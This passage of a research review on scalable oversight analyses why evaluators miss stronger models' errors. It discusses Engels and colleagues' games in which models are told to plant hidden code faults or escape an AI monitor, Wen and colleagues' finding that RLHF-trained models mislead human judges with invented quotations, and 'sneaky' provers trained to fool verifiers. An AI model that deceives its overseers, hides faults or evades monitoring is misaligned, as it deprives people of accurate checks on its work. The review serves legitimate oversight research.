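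Zhou and colleagues used several matching programs and two AI models to check whether each answer matched the key, but these checks cannot detect errors in the key itself. Their filter also keeps almost every problem with a faulty key, because all the models' answers to it will be marked wrong. If the filter left 500 of the 2,347 mathematics problems, and 2% of the keys in the full set were faulty, the rate in the filtered set would be 9%.

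Faulty answer keys cannot account for the fall in detection from 0.68 to 0.17. After filtering, the same faulty problems count once for each generator. The generators differ only in how often they give the true answer to these problems, say 60% of the time for the weaker and 97% for the stronger. The evaluator rejects a real error with probability 0.70 and a true answer with probability 0.05. If 10% of the filtered problems had faulty keys, measured detection would therefore differ between the generators by about 2.4 points. If every key were faulty, the difference would be 24 points, less than half of the observed 51.

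Results on the 181 problems of medium difficulty are further evidence against this explanation. Detection still fell sharply on these problems, even though the key is almost certainly right when 70–80% of attempts match it. But strong generators make few errors on them, so each of their detection rates is a rough estimate.

Faulty keys could also distort the results on difficulty. A problem with a wrong key has a pass rate near zero and counts as very hard. The few outputs marked correct match the wrong answer, so an evaluator that rightly rejects them lowers the measured acceptance rate. Zhou and colleagues repeated the analysis with a measure of difficulty that needs no key. They had Qwen2.5-3B answer each problem eight times and calculated how much the answers varied, from 0 if all eight agreed to 1 if all eight differed. Acceptance again rose on easier problems. This measure counts a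 problem with a faulty key as easy if models agree on the true answer, so such problems probably did not create the trend.

### Errors that evaluator and generator share

Some evaluators solve the problem themselves and accept only solutions that match their answer. The detection rate of such an evaluator is 1 − s, where s is the chance that its own answer matches the generator's wrong one. Zhou and colleagues use this strategy to explain why balanced accuracy fell below 0.5 on hard language problems. On a problem with three options, an evaluator that always picks a wrong one accepts no correct solutions. If the evaluator and the generator choose independently and at random between the two wrong options, the detection rate is 0.50 and balanced accuracy is 0.25. If they choose the same wrong option 80% of the time, the detection rate is only 0.20.

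Shared errors could therefore lower detection even if the generator's reasoning is no more convincing. This could affect the comparison with Qwen2.5-72B, because Qwen3-32B comes from the same developer and Llama-3.1-8B does not.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied how 37 models judged their own and each other's answers on nine test sets. Evaluators tended to accept wrong answers from themselves and from models in their own family. Evaluators that were better at solving the problems accepted more of these wrong answers, but slightly fewer wrong answers from other families. Greater capability can therefore make an evaluator better or worse at detecting errors, depending on whose answers it judges. This is another reason not to describe a pair of models only by the gap in their capabilities.

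Lu and colleagues also found that the more similar the text of two models' solutions was, the more of the generator's errors the evaluator accepted, even when the models came from different families. However, two strong models may produce similar solutions because both are usually right, so this correlation partly reflects capability. Strong models' errors may also be hard to catch because these models check their own work. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3 models' solutions, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a generator has already corrected the mistakes it found, the remaining ones are those that such a check tends to miss.

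A fairer measure of similarity has to allow for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, whereas two that are right half the time will do so on only 50%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure based on

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

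If the two 90% models matched on 91% of questions, κ would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The paper's version also accounts for which wrong answers the models give and how much probability they assign to each. Nine judges, working without an answer key, then marked free-text answers by 39 models. They gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were like their own, and this held after the researchers adjusted for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65).

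In one case, the relationship seems to have outweighed capability. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was the more accurate, at 51% compared with 41%. If the judge accepted 95% of correct answers from both, it caught about 46% of the Qwen model's errors and 62% of the Llama model's. (This is a rough estimate, because the accuracies come from a multiple-choice version of the questions.)

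Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as capability rises. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared only models from different developers. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder. If models' mistakes keep becoming more alike, using an evaluator from another developer will do less and less to avoid shared mistakes.

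Similar style and shared belief can both make an evaluator accept a wrong answer. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models choose between their own answer and another model's when only one was right. The stronger judges were more accurate overall but lost more accuracy when their own answer was wrong. Replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to prefer its own errors. The preference grew stronger when they had the judge paraphrase the competitor's answer so that both were in its own style, apparently because the judge then chose the answer it agreed with.

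Shared errors also make agreement among evaluators weaker evidence than it seems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39. By the standard formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ the correlation, the nine carry as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, though a faulty label would produce the same pattern, because every accurate judge would be marked wrong. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges carried as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and model family mostly did not explain which judges shared errors. By this reckoning, the decline shared by nearly all of Zhou and colleagues' evaluators is closer to three or four independent confirmations than to fifteen.

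Shared errors probably explain part of the decline in detection, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, because the decline also appears for weak evaluators. A weak evaluator's mistakes should have more in common with those of weak generators, so if shared errors were the only cause, it should catch a strong generator's errors more easily than a weak generator's.

### Holding the generator fixed and changing the query

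In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult user requests and had Gemini-3-flash insert errors, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential condition. A second model then revised each flawed answer twice, once with a simulated user comment about the error and once without. Qwen3-8B repaired 77.9% of the errors with the comment and 42.7% without it.

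In 574 cases, only Qwen's revision with the comment repaired the error, so a judge should prefer that revision. When Gemini-3-flash judged such pairs, it preferred the repaired version in 87.7% of cases where it had repaired the same error unaided, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed the comment. The generator and the evaluator were the same in both groups, so the 15.5-point difference must come from the queries and the errors in them.

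The result shows that an evaluator's own ability affects whether it recognises an error. This kind of difficulty is specific to the evaluator, whereas Zhou and colleagues averaged over 15 solvers, which may be one reason they found so little effect on detection. The split does not isolate the difficulty of the request, though, because the errors that Gemini failed to repair may also be more subtle. The lower figure is also somewhat uncertain, since it comes from at most 205 cases and so has a standard error of at least three points.

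Other figures from the study allow a rough estimate of the generator's effect. When Gemini-3-flash wrote the revisions, there were 205 cases in which only the version with the comment repaired the error. A stronger judge, Gemini-3.1-Pro, preferred the repaired version in 54.6% of them, and Gemini-3-flash judged them about as accurately. So on requests that Gemini could not repair unaided, judges chose correctly in 72% of cases when Qwen wrote the revisions and in about 55% when Gemini did. The generator seems to matter about as much as the request here. However, the two sets of requests overlap only partly, and judges could declare a tie, which counted as a failure. Across all requests, ties were much more common for Gemini's revisions (35%) than for Qwen's (14.5%), so part of the drop may come from pairs that looked equally good rather than from errors that looked convincing.

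### Why good rankings can coexist with missed errors

Judges can be much better at telling which of two models is stronger. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tries to estimate the capability of new models from problems that the best earlier models all solve. An AI judge compared a new model's correct solutions with those of models from the previous six months, and the researchers used the results to predict how the new model would do on harder problems. The mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assuming that new models are as capable as the average earlier one. The error was not noticeably larger for new models that were further ahead of the earlier ones, although with 16 new models the study could have missed a moderate trend.

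This is consistent with the fall in detection, because the judge saw only correct solutions and so never had to find an error. Ranking can also succeed when single judgments are poor. If a judge picks the stronger model's solution only 60% of the time, its average over 400 independent comparisons will have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, and the ranking is almost certain to be right. Averaging does not help someone who needs to know whether a particular output is correct.

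Missing errors can even help an evaluator rank models correctly. Suppose a strong generator is right 90% of the time and a weak one 50%, and the evaluator accepts 95% of correct outputs from both. If it detects 17% of the strong generator's errors and 68% of the weak one's, it accepts 94% of the strong generator's outputs and 64% of the weak one's. The ranking is correct, although the evaluator missed 83% of the strong generator's errors. If it had caught 68% of them, it would have accepted 89% of the strong generator's outputs, and the gap between the two models' acceptance rates would have been smaller.

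The ranking method failed badly once, when the first reasoning models appeared in early 2025. In mathematics, the squared error was 6.20 for five reasoning models and 0.24 for three other models from the same months, because earlier judges placed the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low on the capability scale. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error to 3.37, but with so few models this difference could be due to chance. The reasoning models were also much better at mathematics, so either the larger capability gap or their new way of working could have caused the failure. Either cause would look like a threshold in a plot of judge accuracy against capability.

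## Games between models of unequal capability

The generators in Zhou and colleagues' experiments had the task of answering correctly, so any errors the evaluator missed were unintentional. Engels and colleagues studied generators tasked with deceiving, setting 14 language models against one another in four games. Each game was between an overseer (a "Guard" in the paper) and an opponent (a "Houdini") instructed to defeat it.

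- Mafia: five villagers, who act as overseers, talk and vote to find the one player secretly working against them.
- Debate: two debaters argue for opposite answers to a question, and the overseer decides which answer is right.
- Backdoor Code: the opponent adds a hidden fault to a working program, and the overseer reviews the code.
- Wargames: in a role-play about an AI company, the opponent plays an AI trying to escape and the overseer plays its monitor. A third model narrates and decides after five rounds whether the AI got out.

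Debate and Backdoor Code are the games most similar to an evaluator judging whether an output is correct. Mafia and Wargames produce a winner but have no answer to check.

### Two ratings for each model

With a few exceptions (Claude 3.5 Haiku often refused to play Wargames, for example), every model played both roles against every other model. Engels and colleagues used the win rates to give each model two ratings per game, E_G as overseer and E_H as opponent. With these ratings, the Elo formula gives the overseer's chance of winning as

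p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

An opponent 200 points ahead therefore cuts the overseer's chance from 0.50 to 0.24, and one 400 points ahead cuts it to 0.09. Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 100 points to every rating would not change these chances.

Separate ratings for overseer and opponent are useful because greater capability may help a model more in one role than in the other. Suppose overseer and opponent are evenly matched, and a new generation of models gains 100 points as overseers and 300 as opponents. The overseer's chance of winning falls from 0.50 to 0.24 in a game between two equally capable models of the new generation. A single rating per model would still put the chance at 0.50.

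### From general capability to skill in a role

As a measure of general capability, Engels and colleagues took each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They call their curve for skill in a role, with its two plateaus and the slope between them, a "double ReLU". With g for general capability, the formula is

E(g) = E₁ + α[ReLU(g − g₁) − ReLU(g − g₂)],

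where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Up to g₁ both terms are zero and the rating stays at E₁, because the model is too weak to play the game properly. Between g₁ and g₂ the rating rises by α points for every point of general capability. Beyond g₂ the two terms grow equally, so the rating stays at E₁ + α(g₂ − g₁). If E₁ = 900, α = 2, g₁ = 1150 and g₂ = 1300, for example, the rating is 900 for every model up to 1150, 1100 for a model at 1250, and 1200 for every model from 1300 upwards.

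Both plateaus appeared in a simple counting game. Two players take turns raising a count by between 1 and 4, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who starts with 1 can then reach 6, 11, 16 and 21, whatever the other player does. The models wrote programs to play the game. Once a model had found the best strategy, extra capability did not improve its play. Some of the weaker models did not fit the pattern well.

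For each game, Engels and colleagues compared four fits: a straight line (two parameters), a line with a lower plateau (three), a line with an upper plateau (three), and the full double ReLU (four). They chose the fit with the lowest Akaike information criterion, 2(k − ln L), where k is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood of the data under the fit. An extra parameter therefore lowers the criterion only if it raises ln L by more than 1.

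The slopes and intercepts of lines summarize the results of the four oversight games. These lines are weak evidence against plateaus, because the models' Arena ratings run only from 1103 to 1377. A plateau that begins at 1450 would not appear in the data, and the evidence for one that begins at 1340 would come from only two models.

### Slopes in the four games

| Game | Overseer's rating as capability rises | Opponent's rating as capability rises | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 |
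|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises, more steeply than the opponent's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

In three of the four games, general capability helped the overseer more than the opponent. In the researchers' summary of the study, which differs slightly from the paper, the Wargames opponent also improves, though more slowly than the overseer. If overseers and opponents become more capable together, oversight in these three games should get easier.

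If the evaluator stays the same while generators improve, only the opponent's slope matters. By that measure, overseers do worse against stronger generators in Mafia and Backdoor Code, but little or no worse in Debate and Wargames.

Each Debate result pairs one overseer with one opponent model, which implies that the same model argues both sides. A more persuasive model then makes a better case for both the right answer and the wrong one, and the two gains may cancel out, which would explain the flat line. Engels and colleagues say they expected the result for roughly this reason, attributing it to the adversarial nature of debate. The flat line does not show that a strong model's errors are easy to catch when nobody argues against them. The samples are also small, with 20 questions from each of four test sets. The figures in the table come from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions.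 Two other sets gave similar slopes, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, neither role improved much with capability.

In Wargames, the rules may have kept stronger opponents from winning more. Engels and colleagues tried to make capability matter more by limiting each side to five actions and telling the narrator to be strict, but this made little difference. They found that the models used much the same strategies, which may be why the stronger ones did no better. The narrator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may also have limited stronger models, since a clever plan helps only if the narrator correctly judges that it would work.

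### More wins without better-hidden faults

Backdoor Code has the steepest rise for opponents and looks, at first, like the clearest case of errors becoming harder to see. To win, an opponent has to produce an altered program that still passes the ordinary tests, name an input on which it fails, and then get the program past the overseer. Only the last of these depends on the overseer. If V is the share of attempts that meet the first two conditions and D is the overseer's detection rate for the resulting programs, then

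overseer's win rate = 1 − V(1 − D).

Suppose D is 0.60 against every opponent. If a weak opponent produces a working fault in 20% of its attempts, the overseer wins 92% of the games. If a strong opponent does so in 80% of its attempts, the overseer wins 68%. These win rates would put the strong opponent 293 points above the weak one, even though the overseer is equally good at catching both opponents' faults.

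Engels and colleagues found that stronger models produced more working faults, but that these were no more likely to escape detection than working faults written by weaker models. Stronger opponents therefore succeeded more often, apparently without being more sophisticated.

This contrasts with Zhou and colleagues' results, where detection fell steeply as generators got stronger. One possible reason is that the opponents in Backdoor Code start from a correct program that someone else wrote, and their altered version has to pass its tests. The tests would filter out most of the contradictions and careless slips that often reveal a weak model's errors before the overseer sees the code.

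The working faults being compared come from different sets of programs, however. All the opponents had up to five tries at each of the same 225 programs, but weak models succeeded on fewer of them. If those were mainly simple programs, where a fault is easy to spot, the weak models' faults should have been caught more often for that reason alone. No such difference appeared, so something may have offset it. Comparing only the programs on which every opponent succeeded would settle this, as Zhou and colleagues did with problems that every generator had got wrong.

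The game also doesn't measure how often overseers accept sound programs, because they reviewed only programs that an opponent had altered. An overseer that flagged every program would win every game. Part of the small rise in overseers' ratings could therefore come from stronger models flagging programs more readily, rather than being better at telling faulty code from sound code. Debate avoids this problem because the overseer must choose one of two sides.

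### What the crossed design holds constant

Every pair of models in a game works from the same questions, programs or starting situation, so stronger opponents do not get harder tasks. A rise in an opponent's rating is therefore due to the opponent. This removes the most obvious form of the confound between difficulty and capability.

The opponent helps set the difficulty of the overseer's task. It chooses the fault in Backdoor Code, the arguments in Debate and the lies in Mafia. If a strong opponent puts the fault in a part of the program that is hard for anyone to understand, the overseer's task becomes harder, and the opponent's rating reflects both that added difficulty and any skill in disguising the fault. Someone deciding whether to trust an overseer may only need the combined effect. To separate the two, researchers would need to measure how hard each altered program is to review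 by telling people or models where the fault is and asking them to confirm it.

### The success rates at a gap of 400

The percentages in the table are estimates for nested oversight, not observed win rates. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees the next, and so on up to the target. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Engels and colleagues calculated this product for 1 to 20 equal steps along their fitted lines and reported the highest value.

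Suppose overseer and opponent ratings both rise by one point per point of general capability, and overseers have a 300-point advantage over equally capable opponents. If the opponent is 400 points more capable, it is rated 100 points above the overseer, and oversight in a single step succeeds with probability 0.36. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 puts the overseer 100 points ahead in each, and both steps succeed with probability 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41. Three steps give 0.38, so two is best. If overseers have no advantage at equal capability, one step gives 0.09 and two give 0.06, so adding steps lowers the probability of success.

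A single step is always one of the options, so the estimated chance of overseeing the target directly is at most the figure in the table. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, so the true chance could be quite different if the same kind of deception worked at every step.

A gap of 400 is also outside the data, because the strongest and weakest models are only 274 points apart. At least one end of every chain must therefore be an untested model. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest opponents did not succeed significantly more than 50% of the time against the weakest overseers. The estimate that overseers would succeed only 10.0% of the time depends on extending a steep line and assuming that it never levels off. In their summary, Engels and colleagues put the success rate close to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000, which is even further outside the data.

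The 51.7% for Debate should be compared with 50%, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In a single step, 51.7% would be barely better than guessing. The Elo formula would allow the success rate to fall below 50%, towards zero, but with a flat line for the debaters, the chance of a single step succeeding stays the same however large the gap becomes.

### Why the ratings cannot reveal a collapse

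The estimated decline is smooth partly because the Elo formula assumes a logistic curve. Even if overseers suddenly failed whenever an opponent was more capable than them, the ratings would show a gradual decline.

In a hypothetical set of five models, numbered from weakest to strongest, each model, as overseer, wins 90% of its games against opponents no more capable than itself and 10% against more capable ones. The table shows overseer 3's win rates, along with those implied by the ratings that best fit all 25 pairings.

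| Opponent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True win rate of overseer 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Win rate implied by the fitted ratings | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The fit turns an 80-point drop between opponents 3 and 4 into a gradual decline. The fitted ratings would also rise fairly evenly from model to model, so plotting them against capability would not reveal the drop. More games would not help, because the fitted formula cannot represent a step that depends on which two models are playing. In the raw win rates, the drop would appear as a sharp diagonal edge across the grid of pairings. Engels and colleagues print those grids for all four games, so readers can look for such an edge, but they base their conclusions about scaling on the ratings.

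The double ReLU does allow a different kind of threshold, where opponents only become competent at g₁, so an overseer's win rate stays flat up to that point and then starts to fall. With α = 2, an opponent 100 points past g₁ has gained 200 rating points, which lowers the overseer's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.24. With α = 10, the opponent has gained 1,000 points, and the overseer's chance is 0.003. The model can describe something close to a collapse, but only a study with opponents on both sides of g₁ would detect it.

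Chatbot Arena ratings are also an awkward choice for the horizontal axis. They measure which answers people prefer, and people may prefer an answer because it is fluent and confident, qualities that can also hide an error. A model that learned to present its answers better without solving more tasks could earn a higher rating. The ratings would then partly mix capability with sophistication before any games are played. Engels and colleagues suspect that human preferences explain some of the irregular results in the counting game. Pass rates on a fixed set of tasks would better separate capability from sophistication.

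The models are also old. Most of the games took place between February and April 2025, and the strongest player was a version of GPT-4o. None of the 14 was a reasoning model, the kind whose arrival disrupted the ranking method described in the previous section. Engels and colleagues also only instructed the models to deceive and did not train them to, partly because many were proprietary and could not be retrained. A model trained to deceive might have a much steeper slope as an opponent.

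Later work has used the framework for other purposes. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites the games as background to its method for overseeing AI agents that act over many steps. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) borrows the idea that oversight capacity is limited and may not be enough for a given system, but applies it to access instead of capability. An organisation that uses another company's model may have a capable monitor but lack the logs or records of tool use that the monitor needs. Without them, the monitor can miss errors however small the capability gap is.

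## Human evaluators on the same questions before and after a model is trained

Engels and colleagues instructed their models to deceive. Developers rarely do that, but they do train models to produce outputs that people approve of, which might teach a model to hide its errors. To test for this, researchers can have people judge a model's answers to a set of questions, train the model further, and have people judge the new version's answers to the same questions. Because the questions are the same, harder tasks cannot explain a fall in evaluator accuracy. The two versions may still err on different questions, so researchers should use only the questions both versions got wrong when comparing how often evaluators catch errors.

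### A model trained on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used this design to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. People rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgments, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that its outputs score higher. If people approve of some wrong outputs, the reward model will probably score such outputs highly too. The first model can then raise its score by making its errors more convincing instead of making fewer of them.

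One set of tasks consisted of two-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Llama-2-7B, a small open model, picked an answer and wrote an argument for it. Wen and colleagues trained it separately with two reward models, a "task-specific" one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and a "general" one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena.

The other tasks were programming problems, on which Wen and colleagues trained a small coding model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B. A program was correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average. To earn the reward during training, though, it only had to pass the two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The rule's verdicts correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person and another.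 True correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49.

In the main study, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The study used 250 questions per dataset. Evaluators didn't know which version of the model had written an output, and none saw the same question twice. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

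| Setting | Evaluation error, before and after | False positive rate, before and after | Detection rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 59.0%, 34.9% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 53.3%, 29.8% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% | 70.4%, 52.1% |

Evaluation error is the share of judgments that were wrong. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, and their sampling plan implies about 100 such questions per setting. With one judgment per output, each rate would have a standard error of about five points, so increases of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

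The reading comparison is especially well controlled. Each question had only two possible answers, so when both versions of the model were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer and differed only in their arguments for it.

### Leniency or a loss of discrimination

Detection would also fall if people simply became more willing to accept everything. The published changes in approval make it possible to check this. Let a be the share of all outputs that people approved, e the share they misjudged and p the share that were correct. Then

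approved and wrong = (a + e − p)/2,

approved and correct = (a − e + p)/2.

Wen and colleagues report that p barely rose. If it stayed exactly the same, the changes in percentage points are as follows.

| Setting | Approval | Evaluation error | Approved and wrong | Approved and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | +15.6 | +10.8 | −4.8 |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | +7.4 | +8.4 | +1.0 |
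| Programming | +14.3 | +14.4 | +14.4 | −0.1 |

Nearly all of the additional approval went to wrong outputs. More lenient evaluators would also have approved more correct ones, so people seem to have become worse at telling the two apart. (A two-point rise in correctness would move one point from "approved and wrong" to "approved and correct", which would not change the conclusion.)

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from coin flips. With 250 questions, the difference is at most two to three standard errors, which is only moderate evidence that people had fallen below chance. People could also answer that they were unsure, which counted as a rejection.

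### Effort, individual evaluators and a control

Wen and colleagues found no sign that people put less effort into judging the trained model's outputs, which would itself have led them to catch fewer errors. People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. On the reading questions, they used the full three minutes both before and after training. The reading times are less informative, because people who needed more time for the trained model's arguments could not take it. At an ordinary reading speed, three minutes is enough for about a fifth of a passage, so they had to accept much of each argument without checking it.

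Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, so a few unusually gullible people did not cause the result. The programming result is statistically the weakest (p = 0.049) because there were only ten evaluators. Wen and colleagues had dropped applicants who did badly in a practice round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. A less selective group might have missed even more errors.

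As a control, the researchers also trained models with true correctness as the reward and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. The models solved more tasks, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. Further training alone therefore does not explain the main result, and the choice of reward seems to matter. On the reading questions, however, the control model was not rewarded for explaining its answers well, and people often responded that they were unsure. These responses counted as rejections, so confusing explanations could keep the false positive rate low while also making people reject correct answers.

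### What changed in the outputs

Correctness hardly changed in the main experiment, so the study comes close to testing the effect of greater sophistication without greater capability. Before training, the reading model often undermined its own arguments, for example by defending one answer and then choosing the other. After training, it argued consistently for its choice. In one case it supported a wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

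The trained coding model's wrong programs often passed every test that the evaluator wrote, whereas the initial model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Some were closer to correct. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the initial model's passed none. In another, the trained model's program passed fewer official tests than the initial model's (32.6% compared with 58.1%), but the evaluator accepted it and rejected the initial model's.

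In the programming experiment, the training reward imitated the way people check programs, and the model learned to pass that kind of check. This explains the result without assuming that the model persuaded anyone. People who tested programs differently, for example with large or unusual inputs, might have caught more of the errors.

Each setting has only one measurement before training and one after, so the data cannot show whether detection declined steadily or dropped suddenly.

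### The dispute over truncated inputs

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the study's code and reported serious faults in the training. Neither reward model received the question's passage, so neither could assess whether an argument was true, only whether it sounded right. The generator received only the start of the passage, cut to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut passages with the full ones, and it judged that 86–88% no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The generator therefore had to guess most of the time, and could improve its score only by arguing better for its guesses.

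In the programming task, the study's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit might have rewarded dense code, which is harder to read.

Chandna and colleagues first ran the reading experiment with the general reward roughly as published and got a similar result: the reward rose and the share of correct answers fell slightly. The trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. The researchers then made three changes:

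- The generator and the reward model both received the whole passage.
- Llama-3.1-8B, which can read much longer texts, replaced Llama-2-7B.
- The generator had to reason before answering, and the reward model got new instructions.

With these changes, the share of correct answers rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model was no longer raising its reward by giving fewer correct answers.

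It is less clear which change was responsible. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages again but kept the new model and instructions, correctness stayed near 50%, as one would expect, but no longer fell as the reward rose. This does not fit their explanation that the missing text alone caused the original pattern. The new model or the new instructions were enough to stop the decline, and restoring the full passages then produced most of the gain in correctness.

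In their replication, Chandna and colleagues measured correctness with the answer key and approval with a reward model. No people judged the outputs, so the effect on human evaluators remains untested in all three settings. The replication also omitted the task-specific reward and the programming experiment, so two of the three settings were not tested at all. The test with cut passages does not show whether people would have missed more errors. Chandna and colleagues looked for a rising reward with falling correctness, but in the original study people became less accurate while correctness stayed roughly constant.

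Wen and colleagues' reply appears in the version of the critique posted on LessWrong in December 2025. They say the flaws in the reward models were deliberate and meant to imitate flawed human supervision. They argue that the reward model was not given a long article because people with little time cannot check one. They also point out that popular training software often truncates inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the largest developers may face the same problem. They still consider the misleading behaviour unintended because they never instructed the models to deceive people or directly rewarded them for doing so, although they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

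The reply is a reasonable defence of studying flawed training, but it fits poorly with the paper's claim to have used a standard RLHF pipeline. An appendix table does leave the passage out of the task-specific reward model's inputs, but the paper does not mention that the generator's passages were cut. The human evaluators also had the passage for three minutes, so the reward model's supervision was worse than theirs. According to Chandna and colleagues, the first author pointed to earlier experiments in which judges had not seen the story either. Those judges, however, had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

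The critique greatly weakens the case that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It weakens the comparison between the two sets of outputs less, because people did judge both sets and accepted more of the trained model's errors. In one respect, the missing text even helps to isolate sophistication. Both versions were right only about half the time in the general-reward setting, no better than guessing, so capability had little room to change. In the repaired setup, correctness rose by 23 points, and a study of human evaluators would have had to separate that gain from any change in presentation. But the errors in the original study were mostly well-argued guesses, which may differ from the errors of a capable model that has read the whole passage.

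### People judging solutions trained for correctness

A model can also become harder to judge without any reward for approval. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. People with 45 seconds per solution judged outputs from before training, after 3,000 training steps and after 7,000. The main campaign had 75 participants and also covered the paper's other training method. The researchers excluded four participants whose results were no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgments.

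The model solved many more problems after training, but people judged its solutions less accurately and more slowly. OpenAI, where the team worked, reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging highly optimised solutions as when judging less optimised ones. People saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so their accuracy equals their balanced accuracy, which does not show whether they accepted more incorrect solutions or rejected more correct ones.

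These solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and, late in training, became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. They did not become more sophisticated in the way that Wen and colleagues' reading arguments did. An evaluator with 45 seconds might not reach the error. With unlimited time, the decline could be smaller or larger, depending on how much of it came from length and how much from incoherence.

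Task difficulty may also have differed between versions of the model. Kirchner and colleagues excluded problems for which all 128 of a version's attempts were correct or all were incorrect, which was about a third of the problems for a given version. A better model solves more of the easy problems on every attempt, so if they applied this filter to each version separately, the problems left for the trained model were harder on average. They also found that human accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve. Comparing only the problems that remained for all versions would show how much the filter contributed to the decline.

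The decline may still be compatible with Wen and colleagues' control, where training on true correctness caused few additional false positives. If people reject solutions they cannot follow, illegible outputs make them accept fewer solutions without raising the false positive rate. Kirchner and colleagues' measure would capture this loss. For programming, a simpler explanation is that people could run the code without understanding it.

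### Training solutions to be checkable

Kirchner and colleagues also tried to train a model whose solutions were both correct and easy to check. Their method, a prover-verifier game, has two players. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier, in the main experiment a model with a thousandth of the prover's computing budget, scores how likely they are to be correct. Each round has two stages:

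1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples whose answers are known.
2. The prover is told at random to be "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earns the most for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and a sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that it scores highly.

The next round starts again from the original models, but the new verifier also trains on solutions from earlier provers, including the sneaky ones. It learns to resist the tricks that fooled earlier verifiers, so the next prover has to find subtler tricks.

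Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems and people judged its solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, people were about as accurate as they had been with the original model, although the prover was considerably more capable. It still succeeded less often than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

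The sneaky prover's incorrect solutions became harder for people to spot. An early one rambled about the meaning of lemonade and never worked out how many glasses were left. A later one, about the cost of paint, was coherent except that it gave 1150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, and so rounded up to four gallons instead of three. When GPT-4 rated small portions of the solutions, the average rating rose over the rounds but the lowest stayed very low, as would be expected if the errors became confined to a single place.

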